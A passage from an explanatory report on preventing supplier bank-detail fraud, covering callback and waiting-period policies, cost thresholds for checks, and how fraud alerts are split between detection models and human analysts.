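None of the five noticed within 72 hours. An organisation could improve its chances of noticing in time a good deal by phoning an old contact on the working day after the first payment to a changed account and asking whether the money has arrived. In Mobile that call would have fallen on Monday 5 October, just inside the window. Sending such payments early in the week also makes sense, so that banks and suppliers are answering the phone during the first three days.

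### How long to wait after a change

It is better still to catch the fraud before the money leaves. A waiting period gives time for this by holding back payments to a new account for a set time after the change. Naples paid 17 days after the request and still lost $700,000, so the wait helps only if the real supplier hears about the change during that time. Besides making the callback, the organisation should write to every contact it already had on file for that supplier when the request arrived. This gives it a second chance to catch the fraud if the person making the call was careless or a criminal had taken over the phone line.

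The length then depends on how quickly suppliers read their messages. Suppose there is a 40% chance each working day that somebody at the supplier sees the notice of a false change and objects. The chance that nobody has objected after *n* working days is 0.6ⁿ, or about 8% after five days and 0.6% after ten.

But waiting also delays payments to honest suppliers. If the organisation pays a supplier every *T* days, and the supplier changes banks at a random point in the cycle, a wait of *W* days (shorter than *T*) delays a payment in *W*/*T* of cases, by *W*/2 days on average. The average delay across all changes is therefore *W*²/(2*T*), so doubling the wait quadruples the delay. With monthly payments, a one-week wait delays a payment in 23% of honest changes, and the average delay across all honest changes is 0.8 days. For a two-week wait, the figures are 47% and 3.3 days.

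On these assumptions, a wait of about a week is right, since the second week quadruples the delay and catches only another 7% of false changes. If suppliers respond more slowly, with a 20% daily chance of an objection, a third of false changes are still undetected after one week and 11% after two, which makes a two-week wait easier to justify. An organisation can check which assumption is closer by recording how long its suppliers take to answer.

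A week's wait from 24 September would have ended on 1 October, the day before the instalment was due, so it would not have delayed Mobile's payment. But a notice sent to Harbert's known contacts on 24 September would have given them a week to object. In Hilliard and Singapore, where the money left within a day, the wait itself would have provided the time to object.

Most honest suppliers need not be paid late, because the old account usually stays open for a while and the organisation can keep using it until the wait is over. A contract can require suppliers to give a week's notice before they close an account. A supplier whose account has already closed, perhaps because its bank shut it without much warning, would have to wait for its money. On a payment the size of Harbert's, interest at 8% a year would be about $3,200 a day. That is small compared with the sum at risk, though subcontractors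 may be waiting for their share. A small firm owed $8,000 would lose very little interest, but a week without the money could mean missing payroll.

Some early releases are therefore justified, but the organisation should make them harder to get than an ordinary payment, for example by requiring a manager to make a second callback. Impostors also ask for urgent payment, and they would exploit any exception that required only a convincing story.

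## Calculating when a check is worth its cost

One phone call to Harbert would have been worth $14.7 million to Mobile. But nobody could have known in September which call would matter, and an organisation that checks every request pays for hundreds of calls that find nothing. It can decide whether the calls are worth making by comparing expected costs, which are the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability.

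Let *p* be the probability that a bank-detail change is fraudulent and *N* the net loss if the fraud succeeds. Let *r* be the share of frauds that the check catches, and *c* the full cost of one check, including any delay it causes. If nobody checks, the expected cost is *pN*. If somebody does, the organisation pays *c* and still loses *N* in the frauds that the check misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*N*. The check is worth making when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

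*p* × *r* × *N* > *c*.

The left side is the average saving from one check. Dividing both sides by *rN* gives the threshold *c*/(*rN*), the probability of fraud above which a check saves more than it costs on average.

Suppose a callback costs $40 and catches 90% of frauds. A supplier's exposure, the amount that would go to the criminal before anyone noticed, is $80,000. The organisation would recover 30% of that, so *N* is $56,000. The threshold is then 40/(0.9 × 56,000), or about 0.08%. Most clerks would regard a request with a 1 in 1,260 chance of being fraudulent as safe, but it is just worth a call. With an exposure of $500, *N* falls to $350 and the threshold rises to about 12.7%.

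### Where the rule comes from

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify a case, now known as the reject option. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates the best policy, which is to decline when the expected loss from the system's own answer reaches the loss from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If an error carries a loss of 1 and declining a loss of 0.2, the system answers "no" when the probability of "yes" is below 20%, answers "yes" when it is above 80%, and declines everything in between.

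Supplier payments could also have an upper cut-off, above which software refuses the change without a call. If refusing an honest supplier's change costs $500 and a $40 call always shows whether the request is genuine, that cut-off is a 92% probability of fraud. Hardly any request looks that suspicious before a call, so the lower cut-off matters far more.

Chow's simplest case treats all errors as equally costly. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) explained how to choose when costs differ, using card payments as an example where they vary with the amount. In his illustration, refusing an honest purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase when the probability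 of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds 3.8%.

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derived a simpler cut-off for bank transfers. A bank should investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of handling an alert divided by the amount. They give the example of a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud. Letting it through loses €100 on average and investigating it costs perhaps €10, so the bank should investigate even though the transfer is probably honest. The formula assumes that every investigation succeeds and that stolen money is never recovered. Without those assumptions, the cut-off is *c*/(*rN*).

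Retailers have a reason to tolerate more risk of fraud. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. It investigates an order when the probability of fraud exceeds a cut-off that accounts for the lost profit and the customer's irritation as well as the price. The paper rejects simply multiplying probability by price and comparing the result with a limit, because this would send nearly every expensive order to an investigator and delay honest customers. With a 10% profit margin, the cut-off never falls below a 10% probability of fraud, however large the order, because the model assumes that an investigated order earns nothing. A town that phones its road contractor has no sale to lose, so its cut-off can be far lower.

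### A worked example with 2,000 changes

The figures in this example are invented. An organisation handles 2,000 bank-detail changes a year, and four of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.2%. The cost of a call, its success rate and the net loss are the same as above.

If the organisation cannot tell the changes apart, each one has a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent. That is two and a half times the threshold, so the organisation should call about all of them. Each call costs $40 and saves $100.80 on average.

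A detector that flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest changes would catch 3.6 frauds in an average year and flag about 100 of the 1,996 honest changes. Of these roughly 103 alerts, 3.5% would be frauds, or 28 false alarms for every fraud. The alerts are still well worth a call, because each call saves about $1,750 on average.

The other 1,897 changes include 0.4 frauds a year, a risk of about 0.02% each. At that risk, a $40 call is worth its cost only if *N* exceeds roughly $211,000, which means an exposure of about $301,000. The organisation would skip the call for most suppliers.

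| Policy | Calls | Cost of calls | Frauds stopped | Net loss to fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call about nothing | 0 | $0 | 0 | $224,000 | $224,000 |
| Call about every change | 2,000 | $80,000 | 3.6 | $22,400 | $102,400 |
| Call about flagged changes | 103 | $4,100 | 3.24 | $42,600 | $46,700 |
| Call about 50 flagged changes, chosen at random | 50 | $2,000 | 1.57 | $136,300 | $138,300 |

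These yearly averages exclude the cost of the detector. On these figures, calling only about flagged changes saves nearly $56,000 a year compared with calling about every change.

The same detector would do much worse on payments, where fraud is rarer. According to Open Banking, about one payment in 2,500 across the UK payments industry was fraudulent in 2025, and one in 6,000 through its own channel. At one in 2,500, only 0.7% of the detector's alerts would be for fraudulent payments. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower rate for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where banks accept fraud claims on about one transfer in 18,000. The average accepted claim is R$1,975, and victims got back 9% of the money in 2025. The expected net loss on a random transfer is therefore about ten centavos, which is less than it would cost to have a person review it. Neither source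 has figures for bank-detail changes, so the 0.2% in the example remains a guess.

### How much money is at stake

The exposure is the total of all payments that would reach the criminal before somebody noticed the fraud. The $80,000 in the example might be four weekly invoices of $20,000, paid before the supplier asks where its money is. A clerk who counted only the next invoice would put *N* at $14,000 and the threshold at 0.32%. That threshold is above the base rate, so the clerk would wrongly decide not to call.

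An organisation can roughly estimate its exposure by multiplying its average weekly payments to the supplier by the number of weeks it usually takes to discover a fraud, then adding any large invoice due in that time. For a supplier with one big annual contract, the exposure could be almost nothing in May and very large in October, when the payment is due.

The recovery rate is harder to estimate. The FBI's *IC3 FFKC Domestic* leaflet reports that its recovery team froze $507 million of the $833 million lost in the domestic cases it took up in 2025, or 61%. Subtracting the domestic figures from the FBI totals leaves 52% for international cases. Victims had reported these thefts in time for the team to act, so the average victim presumably recovers less. If 61% of the money were recovered in the worked example, the threshold would be 0.14%, and with Brazil's 9% it would be 0.06%. Both are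 below the base rate of 0.2%, so without a detector, calling about every change is worthwhile at either recovery rate.

Calling about every change may not be worth it if losses are smaller. UK Finance figures for invoice and mandate scams on business accounts in 2025 give an average net loss of about £14,300 per case. If a call costs £30 and catches 90% of frauds, calling about every change breaks even when 0.23% of changes are fraudulent. At a rate of 0.2%, the calls would cost slightly more than they saved. However, the average covers only frauds that got past any callbacks and bank checks in place, and it combines small and large firms.

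Averages also obscure rare, very large losses. If one fraud in 200 were as large as Mobile's and the rest were $80,000, the average exposure would be about $153,000. Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes work with Bianca Zadrozny on problems like this, where both the cost and the probability of an error vary from case to case and have to be estimated. For supplier payments, it makes sense to estimate *N* for each supplier. If $14.7 million were at stake, as at Harbert, and 30% were recovered, spending about $1,950 on a check would be justified even for a change that the detector passes as safe.

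### What a check costs

The $40 could be $30 for half an hour of a clerk's time, at $60 an hour, plus $10 for delay. The delay averages $10 per call if one call in ten makes a payment late and each late payment costs an average of $100 in late fees and complaints.

Published cost figures are little help here because most are assumptions. Höppner and colleagues use €10 as an example. Zeimarani and colleagues charge their simulated banks R$50 plus 2% of the amount for blocking an honest transfer, which they state is an assumption. Srivastava and Paul (2026) assume $1 for a human review in *Agentic Commerce Bench*. A finance department could get a better estimate by timing thirty of its own callbacks, including those that take several attempts.

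Srivastava and Paul studied AI agents, software that in this case buys online services without a person approving each purchase. The median payment was $0.007, so a $1 review cost 143 times as much as the payment and would lose money even if fraud were certain. Running their detectors on test traffic, with a person reviewing the alerts, cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. Holding the detector's error rates fixed, they found that the system broke even at a median payment of about five cents. Below that, they suggest reviewing an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, instead of reviewing each payment. Checking a change to a supplier's bank details, instead of the payments that follow it, saves money in a similar way.

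Delay costs more on large payments. The interest on Harbert's instalment is about $3,200 a day, more than the $1,950 that checking an unflagged change would save on average. So a call about a low-risk change to a very large supplier's bank details is worth making only if it doesn't delay the payment. A clerk can usually avoid a delay by calling on the day the request arrives, if the next invoice is weeks away.

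### When staff can make only 50 calls

The rule assumes that the organisation can buy as many checks as it wants at $40 each, but many can't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online shop where analysts look at only around 5% of purchases.

Suppose the staff in the worked example have time for 50 calls and the detector produces 103 alerts. If the detector also gives each alert a probability, they should multiply it by *rN* to get the expected saving, sort the alerts by that figure and call from the top. If the 50th alert has an expected saving of $900, a call with a lower expected saving would take the place of a better one. The effective cost of a call is therefore $900, and the threshold for a supplier with an *N* of $56,000 rises from 0.08% to about 1.8%. If calls vary a lot in length, sorting by expected saving per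 minute gives a better order.

Compared with making only 50 randomly chosen calls, covering the other 53 alerts as well would take about $2,100 of additional staff time and save about $94,000 a year on average. Managers should therefore make time for the extra calls.

When analysts work can matter as much as how many hours they work. In the Pix simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, a suspicious transfer goes through automatically if no analyst reaches it within 30 minutes, or 60 at night. Under one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired this way. Scheduling the same number of staff hours to match when alerts arrived cut that to 2%. With a full team, a fixed threshold did better than a rule that took account of the queue, but this advantage disappeared with half the team. Many of the simulation's inputs were assumptions, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

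An organisation changing its own supplier records doesn't face that deadline and can leave an unchecked change pending, so a staff shortage causes late payments instead of thefts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) sets a workload limit for each analyst.

### Too few frauds to measure

With about four frauds a year, the organisation can estimate its base rate only very roughly. If it sees four in 2,000 changes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.5%, which includes the 0.08% threshold.

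A record without fraud doesn't prove that the fraud rate is too low to justify checks. Under the statistical "rule of three", if an event has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. An organisation that has processed 2,000 changes without a fraud can therefore say only that its rate is probably below 0.15%, and a rate of 0.15% would still justify calling about every change. It would need about 3,800 changes without a fraud to put the rate below the threshold, and criminals may change their habits in the two years this takes.

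The detector's quality is just as uncertain. With the example's figures, skipping the check on unflagged changes makes sense only if the detector flags at least 62% of frauds. A detector that flags exactly 62% will catch all four frauds in about one year in seven, so catching all four in one year is weak evidence that a detector does better than 62%.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes gathering better evidence by having reviewers check a random sample of the cases that software would otherwise decide alone. The software decides a group of cases only after enough results have come in. Deng tested this with simulated audits on three public datasets of card payments and cryptocurrency transactions. Software could decide 67% to 84% of cases, but people still reviewed 24% to 46% of them, partly because of the random audits. Deng also proves that past results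 can't guarantee today's risk without an assumption about how fast fraud changes.

Random audits suit a bank with millions of payments better than a city's accounts payable department. In the worked example, 100 random calls a year about unflagged changes would find a fraud roughly once every 50 years. Proving that the unflagged changes are safe to skip would require a call about each one for roughly two years.

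### When the score is not a probability

The rule also works only if *p* is a real probability. A model is *calibrated* if about 2% of the changes it scores at 2% turn out to be fraudulent, and likewise for other scores. Many models rank cases well without being calibrated. Suppose a model scores a change at 0.05% when the true probability is 0.2%. The clerk skips a call that would have saved $100 on average, and this happens with every change that the model underrates in the same way.

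*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) advises against using it with scores estimated from data. Taken literally, that advice would rule out Chow's rule in nearly every real application. In practice, it means that *c*/(*rN*) is the right cut-off for the true probability, but the corresponding cut-off for the estimated score may be quite different.

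A common and easily corrected error is to treat a model's raw scores as probabilities of fraud. Developers often train a model on equal numbers of frauds and honest cases, because frauds are otherwise rare in the training data. The resulting scores are right only if half of all changes are fraudulent. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting them, which multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. At a base rate of 0.2%, a raw score of 90% becomes a probability of about 1.8%, and the threshold of 0.08% corresponds to a raw score of about 28%. Applying the 0.08% cut-off to raw scores would therefore lead to calls about almost every change, while a raw cut-off of 50% would miss frauds that were worth a call.

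This correction assumes that frauds look the same as they did in the training data and have only become rarer. If they look different now, the organisation has to compare scores with outcomes again. When a model ranks well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan suggests finding the cut-off by trial. Both methods need many known frauds. With only four a year, a sensible compromise is to use the score only to decide which calls to make first.

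### Criminals who learn the cut-off

A model fitted to past fraud becomes less reliable when criminals change their behaviour, and a cut-off gives them a reason to change it. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudulent orders tend to cluster just below a fixed cut-off for investigation. To counter this, Amazon's system gives extra weight to new cases near the cut-off when it updates. A city that sees four frauds a year would have almost no new cases to update with.

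Suppose criminals learn that the detector is more likely to flag newly opened accounts, and start opening theirs a year ahead. If it now flags only half of frauds instead of 90%, the risk that an unflagged change is fraudulent rises from 0.02% to about 0.1%. That is above the threshold, so the organisation should go back to calling about every change, but it may not realise this until it has lost money. Calling about a random sample of unflagged changes would give it an earlier warning. If it called about one in ten, criminals could never be certain of avoiding a check, although nine in ten unflagged changes would still go through without one.

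### Calling about every change or only flagged ones

The FBI leaflet tells victims never to make a payment change without verifying it with the intended recipient, and it sets no minimum amount or score. In the worked example, this rule costs nearly $56,000 a year more than calling only about flagged changes, so it needs a good justification.

The example's 90% detector probably catches more fraud than a real one would. In Srivastava and Paul's tests, detectors caught 44% of attacks when set to flag about 5% of honest traffic, no more at 10%, and 69% at 20%. Those tests used synthetic purchases and included frauds that no detector could have seen, so fraudulent bank-detail changes may be easier to catch. But at 44%, the unflagged changes in the example would carry a fraud risk of about 0.12%, and calling about all of them would cost less than leaving them unchecked. In a simulation by Zeimarani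 and colleagues, a scorer that ranked a fraudulent transfer above an honest one 82% of the time reduced losses by only about a quarter.

Small organisations also have little to gain from a detector. A town with 100 changes a year and the same rates would save about $2,800 a year by calling only about flagged changes, so the software would have to cost less than that to be worth buying. Calling about every change would cost the town $4,000 a year and prevent about $10,000 in losses on average.

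Expected cost is also a poor guide to losses that an organisation can't absorb. Under the formula, one loss of $10 million counts the same as a thousand losses of $10,000. That may be true for a large company, but not for a town that would lose its building budget. The town could reasonably pay more than the average saving to avoid the risk. A fixed rule of calling about every change is also easy to audit, because a missing call is a breach whatever the score was. The calls also show the organisation how often its change requests are fraudulent. If software simply declined suspicious cases, the organisation wouldn't find out which of them were fraud.

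So an organisation about the size of the one in the example should call about every change, and use a score to decide which changes need further checks. If the call works equally well on all frauds, flagged changes that pass it would still carry a fraud risk of about 0.36%. A second call to a different person at the supplier would cost another $40 and save about $180 on average, provided the two calls don't fail for the same reason. For an unflagged change that passed the first call, a second would save about $1.

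For a marketplace that pays 200,000 sellers about $500 each, a $40 call is too expensive. Even a flagged change, with a 3.5% chance of fraud, would justify spending only about $11. The marketplace could instead send an automatic message to the seller's old contact details and hold the change until the seller confirms it. With that many sellers, it would also see enough fraud to test whether its scores are reliable.

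## Dividing alerts between a model and fraud analysts

A town can give each flagged change to any clerk who is free, but a bank or payment company may have hundreds of alerts a day and a team of fraud analysts of varying skill. It has to decide which alerts to leave to software, which to send to an analyst, and which analyst should get each one. Most research on this choice covers card payments and bank account applications, where analysts judge from data on a screen. Their accuracy therefore matters more than it would in a callback, where the supplier can say whether the change is real.

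### Uncertain cases and learning to defer

The simplest method, called rejection learning, gives people the cases where the model's score is least decisive. It goes back to Chow's reject option. It assigns cases without regard to who receives them, and Leitão and colleagues point out that a person may be no more accurate than the model on the cases where the model is weakest.

Suppose an analyst has time to review only one of two alerts. On the first, the model and the analyst each have a 55% chance of being right, because the only evidence is a blurred bank letter. On the second, the model has an 80% chance, while the analyst, who knows the supplier's trade, has a 99% chance. Rejection learning assigns the first alert to the analyst, for an expected 1.35 correct decisions out of two. Assigning the analyst the second alert instead raises that to 1.54.

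*Learning to defer* means training a system to estimate how likely the model and each available person are to be right about a case, then give the case to whichever has the best chance. In the original 2018 version, the developers trained the classifier and the deferral model together so that the classifier could specialise in the cases it would keep.

Leitão and colleagues explain why this approach suits fraud teams badly. The classifier never gets good at the cases that usually go to people, so the system decides them poorly when an analyst is off sick, and the classifier's score is useless as advice to the analysts. Training also requires a human decision on every past case, and a later version for teams required one from every analyst. If ten analysts all reviewed the same alerts, they would get through a tenth as many as if they divided them up.

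### Why the best analyst should not get every alert

If one analyst is better than everyone else at every kind of case, a system that assigns each case to the best person will send that analyst the whole queue.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one alert. Ana would be right about a routine alert 98% of the time and about a difficult one 90% of the time. Ben's figures are 95% and 60%. If the routine alert arrives first and goes to Ana because she is the better analyst, Ben gets the difficult one, and they can expect 1.58 correct decisions out of two. Swapping the alerts raises this to 1.85. Ana is better at both, but her lead is 30 points on the difficult alert and only 3 on the routine one, so her time is far more useful on the difficult alert.

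Software can find the better arrangement only if it considers both alerts before assigning either, so some systems collect a batch of alerts, such as a day's worth, and assign them together.

### How DeCCaF shares out a batch

Alves and colleagues developed DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints", at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. A fraud model first screens every case and raises alerts, and DeCCaF divides only those alerts. A second model, trained on earlier alerts, estimates the probability that each one is fraudulent. That probability also gives the chance that an automatic decision would be right. If the probability of fraud is 30%, accepting the case has a 70% chance of being correct.

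The system then needs the same estimate for each analyst. Its model of human error is trained on records of who handled each alert, what they decided and whether they were right. The analyst's identity is one of the inputs, so a single model covers the whole team and can still identify the kinds of alerts that one person tends to get wrong. Training requires only one analyst's decision per alert, which is all that a working team normally records.

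Both models give more weight in training to the mistakes that cost more. Accuracy alone can be badly misleading. Of every 100 flagged changes, 3.5 are fraudulent on average, and the earlier figures put the cost of a mistake at $56,000 for a missed fraud and $500 for refusing an honest supplier. An analyst who misses 20% of the frauds and refuses 1% of the honest changes is right 98% of the time, but those mistakes cost about $39,700. An analyst who misses 5% and refuses 10% is right 90% of the time, and the mistakes cost about $14,600.

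In the last step, software takes the whole batch of alerts and the number each analyst can handle, and searches for the assignment with the best expected result. Each alert must go to exactly one analyst or to the model. There are too many possible assignments to try them all, so a general-purpose solver looks for a good one within a time limit. Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement from running the solver longer than 60 seconds. Only this step uses the workload limits, so when an analyst is absent, a manager can change one number without retraining anything.

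### Tests on simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues had no large public record of real analysts' decisions, so they simulated teams of nine analysts. The cases came from one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, which were generated from real applications. To produce each analyst's decision, they took the correct answer and switched it to the wrong one with a probability that depended on the application and the fraud model's score.

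The study compared several ways of dividing the alerts in six scenarios, each run 25 times. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

| Honest applications flagged | Wrongful refusals that cost as much as one missed fraud | Model decides all | Random assignment | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
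| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 4.85 |

The paper reports an average cut of 8.4% in the cost of mistakes. This is presumably the gain over another learning-to-defer method, because the gain over random assignment averages about 13%. Mistakes cost about 15% less under random assignment than when the model handled every alert, so involving analysts at all reduced the cost by at least as much as matching them to the right alerts.

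In the first scenario, DeCCaF was no better than random assignment. Missed frauds were so costly there that the simulated analysts missed very few, about nine each in the training records, and the model of human error ranked their decisions less accurately than guessing would. The same was true in the fourth scenario, but DeCCaF still did better than random assignment, perhaps because it chose well which alerts to leave to the classifier. The costs are even more lopsided for supplier payments, where a missed fraud at $56,000 costs as much as 112 wrongful refusals at $500 each.

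An earlier test by the same group had the opposite result. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset with the decisions of 50 simulated analysts on the same kind of application. The researchers tested it in 300 scenarios, varying the batch size, the share of cases that people reviewed, and the number and type of analysts present. In the main tests, the cost-weighted loss was 918 when the model decided alone. Rejection learning, with cases assigned to analysts at random, reduced it to between 746 and 768. Two methods that predicted each analyst's errors did slightly worse, at 765 to 790. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate those errors well.

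The simulated analysts followed a formula in which each feature of an application steadily raised or lowered the chance of error. They did not get bored, ask a colleague or change their habits when they noticed that all their cases had become difficult. The FiFAR researchers accept that a real system would need to be trained on real analysts' decisions. In the DeCCaF tests, the model and each analyst each received about a tenth of the alerts, so the results measure how well alerts were assigned but give little evidence about how many should go to people. The 8.4% is evidence that the method works on analysts of this kind, but a bank should not assume it would get the same figure.

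Real analysts might also object because, if the system works, the best analyst gets the hardest cases and ends up with a worse record than a mediocre colleague. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare analysts fairly and the system can learn how their performance changes.

Few accounts payable departments have enough past decisions to use DeCCaF. Its training set had about 2,900 for each analyst. At the 103 alerts a year in the earlier example, one clerk would need 28 years to make that many. A department that size would do better to write a good callback procedure, which makes differences between clerks matter less.

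### Unfamiliar cases, queues and fatigue

Later work has mostly dropped the assumption that conditions stay the same. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) deals with new kinds of fraud, where past records are a poor guide to both the model's accuracy and the analysts'. Its system estimates how unfamiliar a case is and changes its policy accordingly, for example by sending a very unusual case straight to a person. The system did better than existing methods in the paper's fraud tests. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns how good each decision-maker is during the work, so it doesn't depend on a fixed set of old decisions.

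The best division of work also depends on how many alerts are waiting for review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) applies a penalty for passing a case to a person that rises and falls with the backlog, and its system learns only from reviews that people have finished. In the Pix simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, when the team was halved, 77% of alerts under a fixed rule expired before anyone reviewed them. Under a rule that raised the alert threshold as the queue grew, only 12% expired. That rule stopped 40% of the stolen value at the victim's own transfer, compared with 24% for the fixed rule.

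Total losses were still about the same under both rules, because the fixed rule stopped more of the money later, as criminals moved it between accounts. That happened only because every bank in the simulation used the same rule, so a single bank should pay more attention to the 40% and 24% figures.

A long queue may also make analysts less accurate. Zhang and Rosewarne (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that accounts for people becoming less accurate as their workload accumulates. It did better than methods that treat accuracy as constant. They modelled the decline with curves based on psychological research, so a manager can't use the result to work out how fast a particular fraud analyst tires.

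Even a modest decline in an analyst's accuracy over the day could matter. Suppose an analyst has a 90% chance of catching a fraud at the start of the day and loses half a percentage point with each alert. Forty alerts contain four frauds on average, and the analyst catches 3.2 of them. The manager then lowers the threshold, which adds 40 weaker alerts containing 0.4 frauds on average. If the analyst reviews all 80 in random order, the average number caught falls to 3.1, although there are more frauds to find. If the analyst reviews the 40 stronger alerts first, it rises to 3.4. A team that reviews alerts in order of arrival can therefore lose more money to fraud when it reviews more alerts.

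A manager could measure how much the analysts' detection rate actually falls during the day by planting test frauds at random times and comparing the share they catch early and late.

### What a displayed score does to reviewers

Most fraud systems could show the analyst the model's score, and some also explain it, typically by listing the facts that pushed it up or down. Feedzai staff took part in two experiments on whether this helps real fraud analysts. Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, gave analysts real transactions, showing them the data alone, the data and a score, or the data, a score and an explanation. The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, with the data alone. Their accuracy fell when they also saw the score, and adding an explanation recovered only part of the loss.

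In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) reran the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' ordinary work and found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. The FiFAR paper cites this second study for the view that a model's advice may make analysts quicker and more accurate. The gain in speed therefore looks fairly well supported, but the effect of a score on accuracy seems to depend on the setting. Neither study gives a finance department much reason to pay extra for explanations as a safeguard.

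Reviewers may simply agree with a model's score, but they don't always. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They presumably had other information about the family to check it against, but a payments clerk looking at a forged bank letter may have nothing similar.

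The FiFAR tests suggest that losses can rise when analysts agree too much with the model. One group of simulated analysts relied heavily on the model's score. Their individual error rates were similar to those of the standard group, but losses under rejection learning were about 10% higher, probably because they tended to be wrong about the same cases as the model and so corrected fewer of its mistakes. Baltimore's second approver had the same weakness when looking at the same cheque as the first approver.

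One possible precaution is to hide the model's score until the analyst has recorded a first decision. This slows review somewhat, so it is best kept for large payments and a small sample of the rest. The sample would also show how often each analyst changes a decision after seeing the score, and whether the change is usually an improvement.

### When nobody learns whether a payment was fraudulent

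All of these methods learn from past cases, but nobody knows the right answer for many of those cases. If a shop declines a purchase, it usually never finds out whether the buyer was a criminal. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes people see.

A bad model can look good when the company doesn't find out whether the payments it refused were honest. For example, a model might give high scores to every payment into a newly founded online bank, and the analysts might refuse them all. If the company records the refusals as frauds, its next model will be trained to treat the bank as dangerous. If it leaves them out, the next model will have no examples of such payments. Either way, the company won't discover that most of them were honest.

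Not knowing whether refused payments were fraudulent also makes analysts hard to compare, since one who refuses everything never lets a fraud through. Leitão and colleagues mention a partial remedy: comparing how many payments people refuse with how many frauds they let through. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 1,000 alerts at random and each refuse 100 of the payments. Five of the payments Ana accepted turn out to be fraudulent, as do 15 of those Ben accepted. Because the alerts were random, both probably received about the same number of frauds, so Ana stopped about ten more than Ben. This estimate doesn't require knowing which of the refused payments were fraudulent. The comparison fails if Ana has been getting the hardest alerts, which is another reason to assign some at random.

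Even when a payment is accepted, finding out whether it was fraudulent takes time. According to *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, confirmation of fraud often arrives one to six months after the model's prediction. A model can get steadily worse for that long before the decline appears in the records.

Callbacks largely avoid both problems for the changes they cover, because the supplier confirms or denies each request within days.

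### The cost of auditing at random

Analysts can fill the gap by auditing a random sample of the cases that software would otherwise decide alone. If they chose the cases themselves, they would pick the suspicious ones, and the results would not represent the rest.

Deng illustrates a day under such a scheme with public data on online card payments. Of 3,267 payments, software approved 2,777 and people decided the other 490. People also audited 308 of the payments that software would otherwise have handled alone, for a total of 798 reviews, or 24% of the day's payments. The software was allowed to approve payments automatically based on 6,643 earlier audits, in which 85 of the payments had been fraudulent.

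More auditing can reduce the share of payments that people review. With results arriving three days late, people reviewed 27.0% of these payments in total when the audit rate was 5%. At an audit rate of 10%, the total fell to 23.2% because the extra evidence allowed software to approve more payments alone. It then rose to 29.5% at an audit rate of 20% and to 37.6% at 30%, as the audits themselves took up the analysts' time.

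The workload can also rise far above its average. On a second set of card payments, people reviewed about 35% of cases in a typical hour, but in at least one hour in twenty they had to review every case because there was too little evidence to let software approve any. A manager who staffed for the average would have too few people in those hours.

In Deng's tests on two sets of card payments, software could refuse payments automatically only if no more than 5% of the refused payments were legitimate. The audits never produced enough evidence that it met this limit on either set, so software could approve payments alone but had to leave refusals to people. The audits were simulated and always gave the right answer, but a real auditor would sometimes be wrong.

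If an investigation can't settle whether a refused payment was legitimate, the remaining option is to release a random sample of refused payments and wait to see which prove fraudulent. A shop that does this with 100 purchases of $50, each with a 30% chance of fraud, loses about $1,500 on average. It can then estimate the share of honest buyers among its refusals to within about nine percentage points. Halving that margin would take 400 purchases and raise the average loss to about $6,000. A bank has less freedom to experiment because the money at risk often belongs to a customer.

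For supplier payments, releasing suspect cases is a poor way to learn how many are legitimate. With a 3.5% chance of fraud and a net loss of $56,000, letting one flagged change through unchecked costs $1,960 on average, while a $40 call to the supplier can usually establish whether the change is genuine. An organisation can better estimate how many honest suppliers it turns away by phoning a random sample of those it rejects.

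## Checking the payee's name against the account

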